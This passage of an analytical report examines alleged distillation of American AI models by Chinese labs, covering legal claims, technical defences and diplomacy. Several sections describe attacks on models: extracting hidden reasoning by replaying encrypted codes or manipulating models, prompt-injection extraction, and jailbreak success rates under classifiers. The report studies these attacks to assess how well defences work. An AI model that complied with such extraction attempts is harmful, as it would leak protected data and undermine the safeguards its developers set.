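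A more fundamental obstacle is that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, but its terms barred visitors from copying the transcriptions for commercial use. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode Genius's contract claim. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation", because an AI company also probably doesn't own the text it is trying to control.

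That ruling does not bind courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, and some other appeals courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts. The argument also applies only to the ban on training. Rules against false identities, resale or use from China do not control the copying of text, so copyright law is much less likely to override them.

Proving the loss could be difficult too. At the prices assumed earlier, Alibaba's alleged exchanges would have cost about $23 million to $57 million. If Alibaba had paid only a fifth of that through discounted subscriptions, Anthropic could try to claim the remaining $18 million to $46 million. If Alibaba had paid in full, Anthropic would have to show how many customers it lost because Claude's answers had improved Qwen, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how large that improvement was.

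Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract "the real battleground" but warns that it is not an absolute barrier. A provider that won a contract claim might still collect little, because Chinese courts do not reliably enforce American judgments. This is less of a problem with Alibaba, which lists shares in New York and sells cloud services in the United States.

### Copyright

A copyright claim would probably fail at the first step, proving ownership of the text. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that under American law an AI system cannot be an author, and that copyright protects AI-generated text only where a person contributed enough of the authorship. Anthropic's staff do not write Claude's answers. If anyone contributes to a particular answer, it is more likely the customer who wrote the prompt.

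Anthropic has also given up most of any claim it had to its models' outputs. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* explains that business customers own the outputs and that Anthropic assigns its own interest in them to those customers. A court might decide that a customer who breaks the terms loses this benefit, but Anthropic would then keep only its original interest, and it may never have had one.

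Copyright protects a model's software as written text, but not the functions it performs. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applied this distinction to an experiment in which researchers rebuilt models by sending queries to a prediction service. The rebuilt models might work differently inside, so they would not infringe. A student model trained on Claude's answers is in much the same position, since its developer never sees Claude's code or weights.

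The American developers would have no stronger case under patent law. Sokhansanj notes that distillation does not by itself copy a patented method and that the developers have not claimed it does.

### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Improper means include misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by examining it.

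Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because Anthropic sells them to anyone with an account. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, which examines European law, says it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat the answers as secret when thousands of users can see them. Querying the model on a large scale does not by itself make them secret. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), which is mainly about using AI to analyse software, says trade-secret law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive. Reverse engineering violates that law only when the method involves some other legal violation.

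The accusers can reply that the companies used improper means to get the information. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that reverse engineering is a defence for someone who owns a product outright, while an API customer has only a licence with conditions. On this view, using fake accounts, shared credentials and routers that hide a request's origin is improper. That may well be right, but lying to get information doesn't make it a trade secret if it was never secret.

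Some lawyers therefore look for the trade secret inside the model. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* quotes a theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, which the owner makes available only through controlled access. The theory fits commercial reality, but a distiller gets only examples of Claude's behaviour, not a copy of what Claude has learned as it is stored in the model.

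The best precedent for the accusers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife let the public look up quotes one at a time, and its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the database as a whole could remain a trade secret even if the individual quotes were public. Alibaba allegedly collected more than three times as many exchanges with Claude. But Compulife already had a database that its competitors could copy piece by piece, whereas Claude writes each answer when a customer asks for it. Sokhansanj notes that the case involved alleged copying of software code, and thinks trade-secret claims over ordinary distillation are very unlikely to succeed.

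Access to hidden reasoning traces could change that conclusion. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained this reasoning by replaying the codes that stand in for it in Claude's responses. It also described an unnamed lab that sent over 12,000 test requests with different extraction techniques. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

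These facts fit the legal test much better. Anthropic hid the traces from customers, protected them with technical measures, and found in its own experiment that they were more useful for training than summaries. The companies would probably argue that Claude gave them the traces when prompted, and that a secret is poorly protected if a paying customer can get it by asking. But the law requires only reasonable protection, and most of the test requests failed, which suggests that Anthropic's measures had some effect.

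The argument is weaker against Alibaba, whose fixed instruction allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible part of the reply. A court might treat that text as an ordinary answer. The argument is weaker still for models that showed customers their reasoning, as Claude 3.7 did.

The closest American test case ended without a ruling on the merits. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical, accusing it of extracting trade secrets through prompt injection. OpenEvidence also alleged breach of contract, unauthorised computer access and circumvention of technical protections, according to Rutgers University's Institute for Information Policy and Law. Sokhansanj mentions a jailbreaking case, probably this one, that settled before a judge considered its merits.

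A plaintiff would also need specific evidence about the defendant's conduct. A federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Anthropic's account of Moonshot is more detailed than xAI's allegations, but Anthropic would have to support it with records it has so far kept private.

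Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under the act for copying confidential files from inside the company. Axios contrasted his 2024 indictment with the distillation campaigns, and none of the six companies is accused of anything similar. The act's most serious offence also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The agencies' claim that Beijing was "likely" aware of the copying would not establish this, because it concerns what the government knew, not what the companies knew or intended.

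### False accounts and stolen keys

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by deliberately accessing it without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his job. The court held that he had not violated the act, because he was entitled to see the information even though his purpose was improper.

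Similarly, a customer who gets Claude's answers through a valid account and then trains a model on them breaches the contract but probably doesn't violate the CFAA. Sokhansanj thinks the companies face more legal risk if they used false accounts or other people's credentials to return after a provider had revoked their access.

Earlier cases support this. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held that a company violated the act when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the first. If Anthropic can show that Alibaba's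 staff knew about the ban and arranged the move, its case would look a lot like Facebook's.

The case against the companies would look stronger if they knowingly used the stolen API keys that some transfer stations allegedly rely on, as the defendants in *Cuomo* used other people's logins. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some resellers pool free API credits, resell unused quotas or split subscriptions, which may be technically legal. A Chinese lab that buys cheap access may not know which of these methods the reseller used. Prosecutors would need evidence that the lab knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

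False identities could also support a charge of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying about something important. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so a customer's identity is important to it. Having paid for Claude would not by itself be a defense, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who lies to obtain a contract can be guilty of fraud without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that Claude's answers count as property, which courts have not settled.

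The resellers are easier to charge with fraud than the labs because they opened most of the accounts. MiniMax may be an exception because it allegedly runs a reseller through a shell company. Owning a shell company is legal, but if its staff lied to Anthropic about who the customer was, MiniMax could not easily blame an independent middleman.

### Export controls

Anthropic itself chose to leave China off its list of supported regions. It cites national security but describes the restriction as a limit on what it offers commercially. American export controls apply mainly to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach certain foreign users. The Commerce Department has generally not treated a foreign customer's use of software on an American company's servers as an export of that software, and distillers use Claude in this way.

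Export law could still restrict some replies. Detailed technical information that requires an export licence would need one even if Claude gave it to a Chinese customer in a chat reply. But most of what the six companies allegedly collected was ordinary coding, reasoning and writing, which export law does not restrict.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as copying Claude, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If Moonshot violated export controls on chips, that would be unlawful even if it had never used Claude.

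Z.AI's case is the closest to an export violation, because the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, as Just Security notes. Suppliers need a licence to send it anything the export rules cover. But if those rules don't cover Claude's answers, the listing doesn't make it illegal for Z.AI to receive them.

### How Chinese law might apply

Chinese law regulates the alleged conduct even though, as Caixin Global's specialist pointed out, it has no clear definition of distillation. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised from October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts fair competition. Apart from the requirement of harm, this closely matches what the American companies allege. A defendant could object that Claude's answers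 are not data Anthropic "holds", since Claude writes them for the customer.

Chinese courts have also protected AI models under this law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against the maker of a camera app that had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning photographs into comics. The company had copied the model itself, which is closer to stealing weights than to distillation, but the ruling shows that a Chinese court can find it unlawful to exploit a competitor's investment in a model.

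Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to recognize copyright in AI output, but their reasoning would not help Anthropic. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with an AI model, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own creative work. It did not regard the model's developer as the author. If a court applied that reasoning to text, any copyright in an answer that Moonshot had obtained from Claude would more likely belong to Moonshot than to Anthropic. Prompts generated in bulk, however, would probably show too little creativity for anyone to own copyright in the answers.

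The Chinese companies' customers may have a stronger case than Anthropic. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot probably violated privacy laws by relaying users' requests, some containing personal information, to Claude. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people, and get their separate consent, before sending their personal information to another company abroad. If the allegation is accurate, the companies may have broken Chinese law to copy an American model. Chinese regulators could act on this without accepting the US government's view of distillation.

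### Why nobody has sued the six

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit or prosecution against any of the six companies over distillation. Anthropic had not announced a suit when Lichtenberg reported its first accusation in February.

The missing definition can only be part of the reason, since contract and computer-access claims don't need one. Still, lawmakers have heard that existing law is inadequate. According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress in May 2025 to create a new crime covering distillation that violates terms of service.

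Just Security, which supports sanctions, says criminal indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. But indictments can still work when the accused travels abroad. Uren reported in May that Italy had extradited Xu Zewei, an alleged Chinese government hacker, whom police had arrested while he was on holiday in Milan. An engineer under indictment would have to avoid countries that might extradite them.

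American companies have sued overseas resellers of stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that used stolen keys to sell access to OpenAI models that Microsoft hosted. It later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. The seizure was a limited remedy, but it interrupted the group's business without Microsoft having to collect damages abroad.

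Two other risks probably do a lot to discourage Anthropic and OpenAI from suing, though neither company has cited them. Either could make even a justified lawsuit a bad decision. In court the companies would have to reveal some of the evidence they use to identify distillers, and the defendants could study it to avoid detection. They could also lose, and a ruling that copyright law overrides their contractual ban on training competing models would let law-abiding companies, including American ones, ignore a rule they now mostly respect.

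### Which acts are most likely to be unlawful

The table ranks the alleged acts by how likely they are to be unlawful, assuming each happened as described. It includes SenseTime, which is not one of the six accused companies, because SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations.

| Alleged act | Who allegedly did it | Strongest legal claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using stolen cards or API keys | Resellers | Fraud and computer-access law | Almost certainly unlawful; a lab would be liable only if it knowingly took part |
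| Secretly sending customers' personal data to Claude | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Chinese privacy law | Probably unlawful without the customers' consent |
| Returning through new false accounts after a ban | Alibaba | Computer-access law and fraud | Probably unlawful if its staff knew of the ban |
| Recovering hidden reasoning traces | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Trade-secret law | Could go either way; no court has decided |
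| Training a competing model on ordinary answers | All six | Contract | Probably a breach by whoever accepted the terms, but the ban may be unenforceable |
| Buying recorded conversations with Claude | SenseTime | Inducing a breach of contract | Probably lawful unless the buyer knew how the seller got them |
| Distillation in itself | All six | None | Lawful |

StepFun is probably in the best legal position of the six. The agencies say it pooled its employees' accounts and trained on the answers, which would breach the providers' terms, but nobody has publicly accused it of recovering hidden reasoning or passing on customers' data. Moonshot and DeepSeek face the widest range of possible claims, even though Alibaba allegedly collected several times as many exchanges as the two combined.

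## Whether technical defences work

American AI companies have not sued the six, so they depend on their own defences. Some defences find and close the accounts that collect answers. Others keep the most useful text out of the answers, make the answers worse for training, or mark them so that a provider can recognise a copy later. Anthropic and OpenAI reported large improvements in autumn 2026, but their figures mostly measure how much text leaves their systems, which is only a rough guide to how much a rival's model learns.

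### Finding the accounts

The signs of distillation that ExecutiveGov lists from the advisory mostly concern volume, such as usage out of proportion to the price of a subscription. Volume reveals little if a distiller spreads its requests across many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). That is about four each, far too few to trip a limit on individual accounts.

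OpenAI therefore looks for linked accounts and closes them as a group. It says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026).

These totals are hard to interpret, because a high number of bans could also mean that distillers can easily replace banned accounts. Anthropic said in February that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and that new accounts replaced banned ones. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, expects the proxy services to keep creating accounts as long as the business is profitable and carries little legal risk.

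Bans are less likely to make the business unprofitable when a distiller gets more exchanges out of each account. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly drew about 850 exchanges a day from each account. If an account costs $20 to set up (an assumed figure) and lasts one day, replacing it adds about 2 cents to each exchange. A reply of 10,000 tokens costs 15 cents at the price assumed earlier, so Anthropic would have to close each account within about four hours to double Alibaba's costs.

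The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed averaged only about 56 per account. At $20 an account, that adds about 36 cents to each request, unless the accounts also carried other traffic. Bans therefore cost a distiller much more when good detection has already forced it to send few requests through each account.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

Closing accounts does nothing about answers a distiller has already collected, so providers also try to keep reasoning traces out of the answers their models give. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got around this by getting Claude to turn the codes that stand in for its reasoning back into text. OpenAI found a similar method in the July campaign against its models. It said the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, and had not broken its encryption or got into a database.

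Anthropic's main response is a feature called preserved thinking, which it introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, when a customer's software sends back one of these codes, the API makes two checks:

- **The model.** Each model can read reasoning only from a fixed list of models. Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of earlier Claude models, but they can't read Fable 5.1's.
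- **The history.** The instructions, the list of tools and all the messages that came before the reasoning must be the same as when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the API either rejects the request or drops that piece of reasoning and all later ones.

A code copied into a different conversation fails the second check, so Claude never sees the reasoning it would have to write out.

OpenAI built similar checks into GPT-6.2, which it released on 17 November. It also trains its models to refuse questions meant to draw out their reasoning, and runs classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) over requests and replies. These classifiers also inspect the values a model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

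OpenAI tested its defences with six attacking models, which had only the information available to an outside customer and adapted their approach to the replies. On average, they extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for extracting reasoning about the question in progress fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, 日本時事新聞 reported.

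That is a very large improvement, though some of it may come from changes in the newer model that are unrelated to the defences. A patient attacker can also succeed many times despite a low average success rate. At 0.2%, the lab that allegedly sent Claude over 12,000 test requests would still have succeeded about 24 times. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry it after each update, which should reduce how long any method the lab found keeps working.

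Google has said less about its defences. In February it reported that its systems had recognised the campaign against Gemini's reasoning in real time.

Protecting the trace achieves less the more a student model can learn without it. To compare summaries with full traces, OpenAI tested two copies of one student model on finding and exploiting software flaws. The table shows their scores in per cent.

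| Test | Reasoning allowed | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |

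Training on full traces worked better than training on summaries when the student model could reason at length. When its reasoning was limited to a short length, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the student trained on full traces had learned to write long traces that it could not finish. Even in the long tests, the student trained on summaries achieved more than 70% of the other student's score after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has good reason to protect the traces, but a rival can still learn a lot from the summaries.

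### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

On 12 October Anthropic said "early evidence" suggested that its new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more exact claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, so the figure covers reasoning and not ordinary answers. According to 日本時事新聞, it also covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it leaves out the cloud companies that sell Claude.

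Anthropic can count only the extracted tokens it detects. A distiller using a method Anthropic missed would look like an ordinary customer, and the total would fall even though the copying had continued. Some distillers may also have moved to a cloud company or another provider's models. Anthropic calls the evidence early, which leaves open whether the fall will last once distillers have had time to adapt.

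Even a lasting fall of this size would affect some companies more than others. A 99% fall would have left Alibaba with 1.5 million of its alleged 151 million exchanges, still nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Z.AI's 3.4 million would have fallen to 34,000, which might be enough to teach a model one skill but probably not a wide range of them.

Anthropic relies partly on a pair of classifiers to defend against copying. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why Anthropic had already used this arrangement against dangerous requests. A classifier that read both sides of a conversation more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks, but it increased computing by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes only those that look suspicious to the larger one. If 5% of exchanges are passed on, the larger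 classifier increases computing by an average of 2.5%.

The arrangement also reduces wrongful refusals, because the cheap classifier can be oversensitive without blocking anyone. If it flags 5% of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly blocks 2% of those, the overall error rate is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Anthropic says its actual error rate is below 0.1%. Yang adds that the company considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's November document gives no error rate.

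An error rate of 0.1% can still affect many people, because an agent may send hundreds of requests in one job. If the errors were spread at random, the chance that a job of 500 requests would meet at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Mistaken blocks probably fall mostly on a few customers whose work resembles extraction, such as people who ask Claude to explain its steps in detail. These customers would be blocked often, while most others never would be.

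A large share of blocked requests may also come from honest customers. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt, and the classifiers catch 95% of these but also block 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, they would block 950 extraction attempts and 999 honest requests.

### What legitimate customers pay

Anthropic charges for blocked requests, which it acknowledges is a drawback. The charge makes sense against distillers because each failed attempt costs them money, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked.

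Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers have had to change their software. Preserved thinking does not affect people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps, but it causes problems for programs that edit a conversation while it is under way, for example by updating the date in the instructions or shortening old search results to save money. To limit the disruption, Anthropic enforces the history check by default only on accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer with an older account may therefore see no errors while customers with newer accounts do.

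OpenAI's customers face much the same problem. When the API drops earlier reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI offers a tool that shortens long conversations without this loss.

Hiding a model's reasoning affects all customers, including those no provider has suspected of copying. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes searching the logs of Anthropic's coding tool for Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character code with no text. Customers can get the full reasoning only through an enterprise agreement, so McCanna warns developers not to promise an audit trail based on these logs. O’Shei objects that reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices.

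A summary will be enough for most customers, but a company trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong files may need more, because the summary may omit the step where the agent made its mistake.

### Replies that teach badly

Researchers have also looked for ways to make reasoning traces poor training material while keeping them readable for customers. The agencies recommend something similar for suspected distillers.

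An early method, Antidistillation Sampling, changes the probabilities from which the teacher model picks each token. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) develops the idea by training a small add-on for the teacher. The add-on moves probability between tokens that were already likely, in ways that make the text less useful to a student model. A penalty during training keeps the result close to the original model.

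The bank's assistant shows why this is difficult. After "Your card has been", the teacher gave "blocked" a probability of 0.7 and "replaced" 0.2. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.3 produces a divergence of only 0.027 by the earlier formula. But the assistant would then wrongly tell customers more often that the bank had replaced their card. Small changes are safe only where the alternatives are equally correct, and a program can't always detect those cases.

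Altered traces can also look odd, and the agencies say the Chinese companies check replies for signs of tampering. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a method designed to make the alterations harder to notice, and reports that student models trained on the altered traces still did worse than those trained on normal ones.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the teacher model's reasoning trace after the teacher has produced it. The rewritten traces harmed stronger student models more than weaker ones, possibly because the stronger ones were better at learning the faulty reasoning. That would help American providers, since the companies accused of copying them train very large models, but extending the result to a model like Kimi K3 is a guess. Further reinforcement learning might also repair the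 damage, since Javaheri and colleagues found that it could make up for missing traces.

If providers make such changes in secret, as the agencies advise, an honest customer mistaken for a distiller has no chance to correct the error. A bank that sends hundreds of thousands of similar questions about lost cards looks a lot like a distiller. If the provider blocks it, the bank sees an error and can complain, but if the provider quietly gives it shallower reasoning, the bank sees only that its assistant has become less reliable and may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software.

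Outside evaluators could also receive altered replies, because they send long series of standard problems and often repeat them. If these replies lowered a model's score on a 500-problem test from 80% to 75%, the model would get 25 fewer problems right. A safety researcher who measured a model's hacking skills from such replies could publish a result that understated the danger.

The agencies' answer is to tell evaluators about the changes, but a provider can tell only the evaluators it knows about. Some prefer to test through ordinary accounts so that the company can't give them special treatment, and they would lose that protection by identifying themselves. Silent alteration is therefore hard to justify on suspicion alone, and a visible block does less harm when the provider is wrong.

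### Marking outputs

The trace-rewriting study also hid a watermark in the rewritten text, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a student model may pick up in training. The watermark could help a provider prove copying, but it does not prevent it.

As a simple example, a provider could make its model favour one of two equivalent phrases, such as "so" over "therefore", at points chosen by a secret rule. An unrelated model would follow the rule about half the time. If a student trained on the marked text followed it 55% of the time, the provider would need about 1,600 such choices to put the result four standard errors above chance:

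(0.55 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 1,600) = 4

The provider needs only the suspected model's replies for this test, and anyone can generate those with an open-weight model.

A watermark match would show that a model had learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. Customers publish many of Claude's answers on the web, and DeepSeek says it collected OpenAI answers there unintentionally. A provider could strengthen the evidence by giving each suspected group of accounts its own watermark. If a model then carried one group's mark, the web would be a much less likely source.

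### Sharing information between providers

A distiller that loses its Claude accounts can turn to GPT or Gemini, and a reseller may hold accounts with all three. OpenAI says it passes clues about distillers' methods to other providers, and recommends that companies agree with their partners on common standards for closing accounts. Without them, a reseller can send its traffic through whichever partner is least strict.

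Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required businesses to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, 日本時事新聞 reported. Companies that only build the models into their own apps don't need approval. The rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an unapproved reseller's accounts without having to prove that anyone trained a model on the replies. It will probably also make business harder for small, honest aggregators, which have to wait for approval from a company that competes with some of their other suppliers.

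Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how much of its progress came from shared information.

### The delays reported in November

If the defences work, Chinese companies that relied on American answers should start to fall behind. The Business Times reported on 26 November that this had begun and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese AI development. Its main evidence was the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

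Only one of the two unnamed people who described the delay linked it to safeguards against distillation, and only in part. That person said Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that new American limits on overseas computing could push that into early 2027 or later.

Readers can't judge how the source knew, or whether "partly" meant most of the delay or a few days. An insider would have little reason to invent the link, because it implies that Z.AI depended on copying. But a person "familiar with the matter" may not be an insider, and someone who wanted to excuse a late product might prefer to blame an American company.

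The model's size is another possible explanation. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. If both models use a similar share of their parameters for each token, GLM-5.5 needs about four times as much computation per token. Training runs on that scale can easily overrun without outside interference.

The dates also limit how much the safeguards can explain. OpenAI introduced its strongest protections on 17 November, too late to have much effect on a release planned for that month. Anthropic's began in late summer and are a likelier cause. But Z.AI had allegedly already collected millions of exchanges in June and July, and it could still train on those. The safeguards would have mattered mainly if Z.AI also needed answers from newer models or help from Claude in judging its own model's work.

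In the report on Moonshot, people familiar with the company said the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot considers computing power essential. The forecast does not cover how losing Claude would affect the company, and it is not evidence that the defences against distillation are working.

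Both kinds of pressure increased in the same few months. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, two days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two kinds of pressure as a joint clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. Chinese companies may have changed their plans before the rule took effect, so even a delay before that date could be partly due to chips.

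The reports are consistent with the defences working, and they give some support to the view that Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. They can't show how much the defences slowed Z.AI. To measure that, outsiders would need to see a company lose access to Claude and GPT while its supply of computing power stayed the same, and by late November no company was in that position.

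## How the two governments acted on the accusation

After the advisory, the US government took several steps on Chinese AI, including the November chip rule, but few were aimed at distillation. As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have penalized any of the six companies for copying American models. It also kept negotiating with Beijing about AI throughout the autumn.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

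The agencies published their advisory 16 days before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Kratsios's April memorandum also came a few weeks before a summit, Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the memorandum among several hostile American moves before that visit, along with sanctions on Chinese oil refineries. These two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, because the presidents scheduled four meetings between May and December, and many American announcements about China were bound to come shortly before one. The release of Kimi K3 in July explains the timing of the advisory at least as well as the September summit does.

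Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the preparatory talks. In July he had named sanctions and the Entity List as possible responses to distillation. A week after the advisory, he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Distillation could easily have come up under that agenda, since the American complaint is that Chinese companies copied closed models and released the results as open ones.

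The published accounts of the summit don't show anyone raising the accusation. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to artificial intelligence) and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government explained which incidents would count. In China's account, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Major differences over AI remained unresolved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026).

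In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help with one of the concerns behind the accusation, American officials' claim that copied models lack proportionate safeguards. Better testing would address that concern however a developer had trained its model, but it would not address Anthropic's commercial complaint.

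The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither an agreement on military AI nor distillation.

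Both sides had reasons to leave the subject out. China denies the accusation, and the United States would have had to reveal some of its evidence to press the point. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for a related business meeting, thought the leaders might prefer easier subjects such as farm trade, which could show results and build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University researcher, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very hard for them to act together (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*).

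### Leaving the defence to companies

The mildest option for Washington was to let American companies protect themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that David Sacks took roughly this view after Anthropic announced new safeguards in October. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for quick government intervention in the market for open models. Companies can act faster than regulators, and their defences don't take Chinese models away from the American startups that use them.

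The main objection to Sacks's approach comes from Anthropic, which called on other model providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences because distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. That service would also have a financial reason not to examine its traffic closely. Alibaba's alleged traffic may have been worth tens of millions of dollars, and a provider that turned it away would lose that money while its competitors shared the benefit. The approach therefore works best if providers cooperate, which the agencies asked them to do without offering any legal protection for cooperating.

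### The Entity List

Supporters of sanctions, such as Just Security, want the penalty for distillation to exceed the price of replacing banned accounts, and adding the companies to the Entity List would achieve this.

By June, an interagency panel had already approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The reported reason was DeepSeek's help to China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). If the White House would not blacklist DeepSeek on that ground while preparing to meet Xi, it was unlikely to do so over a breach of Anthropic's terms.

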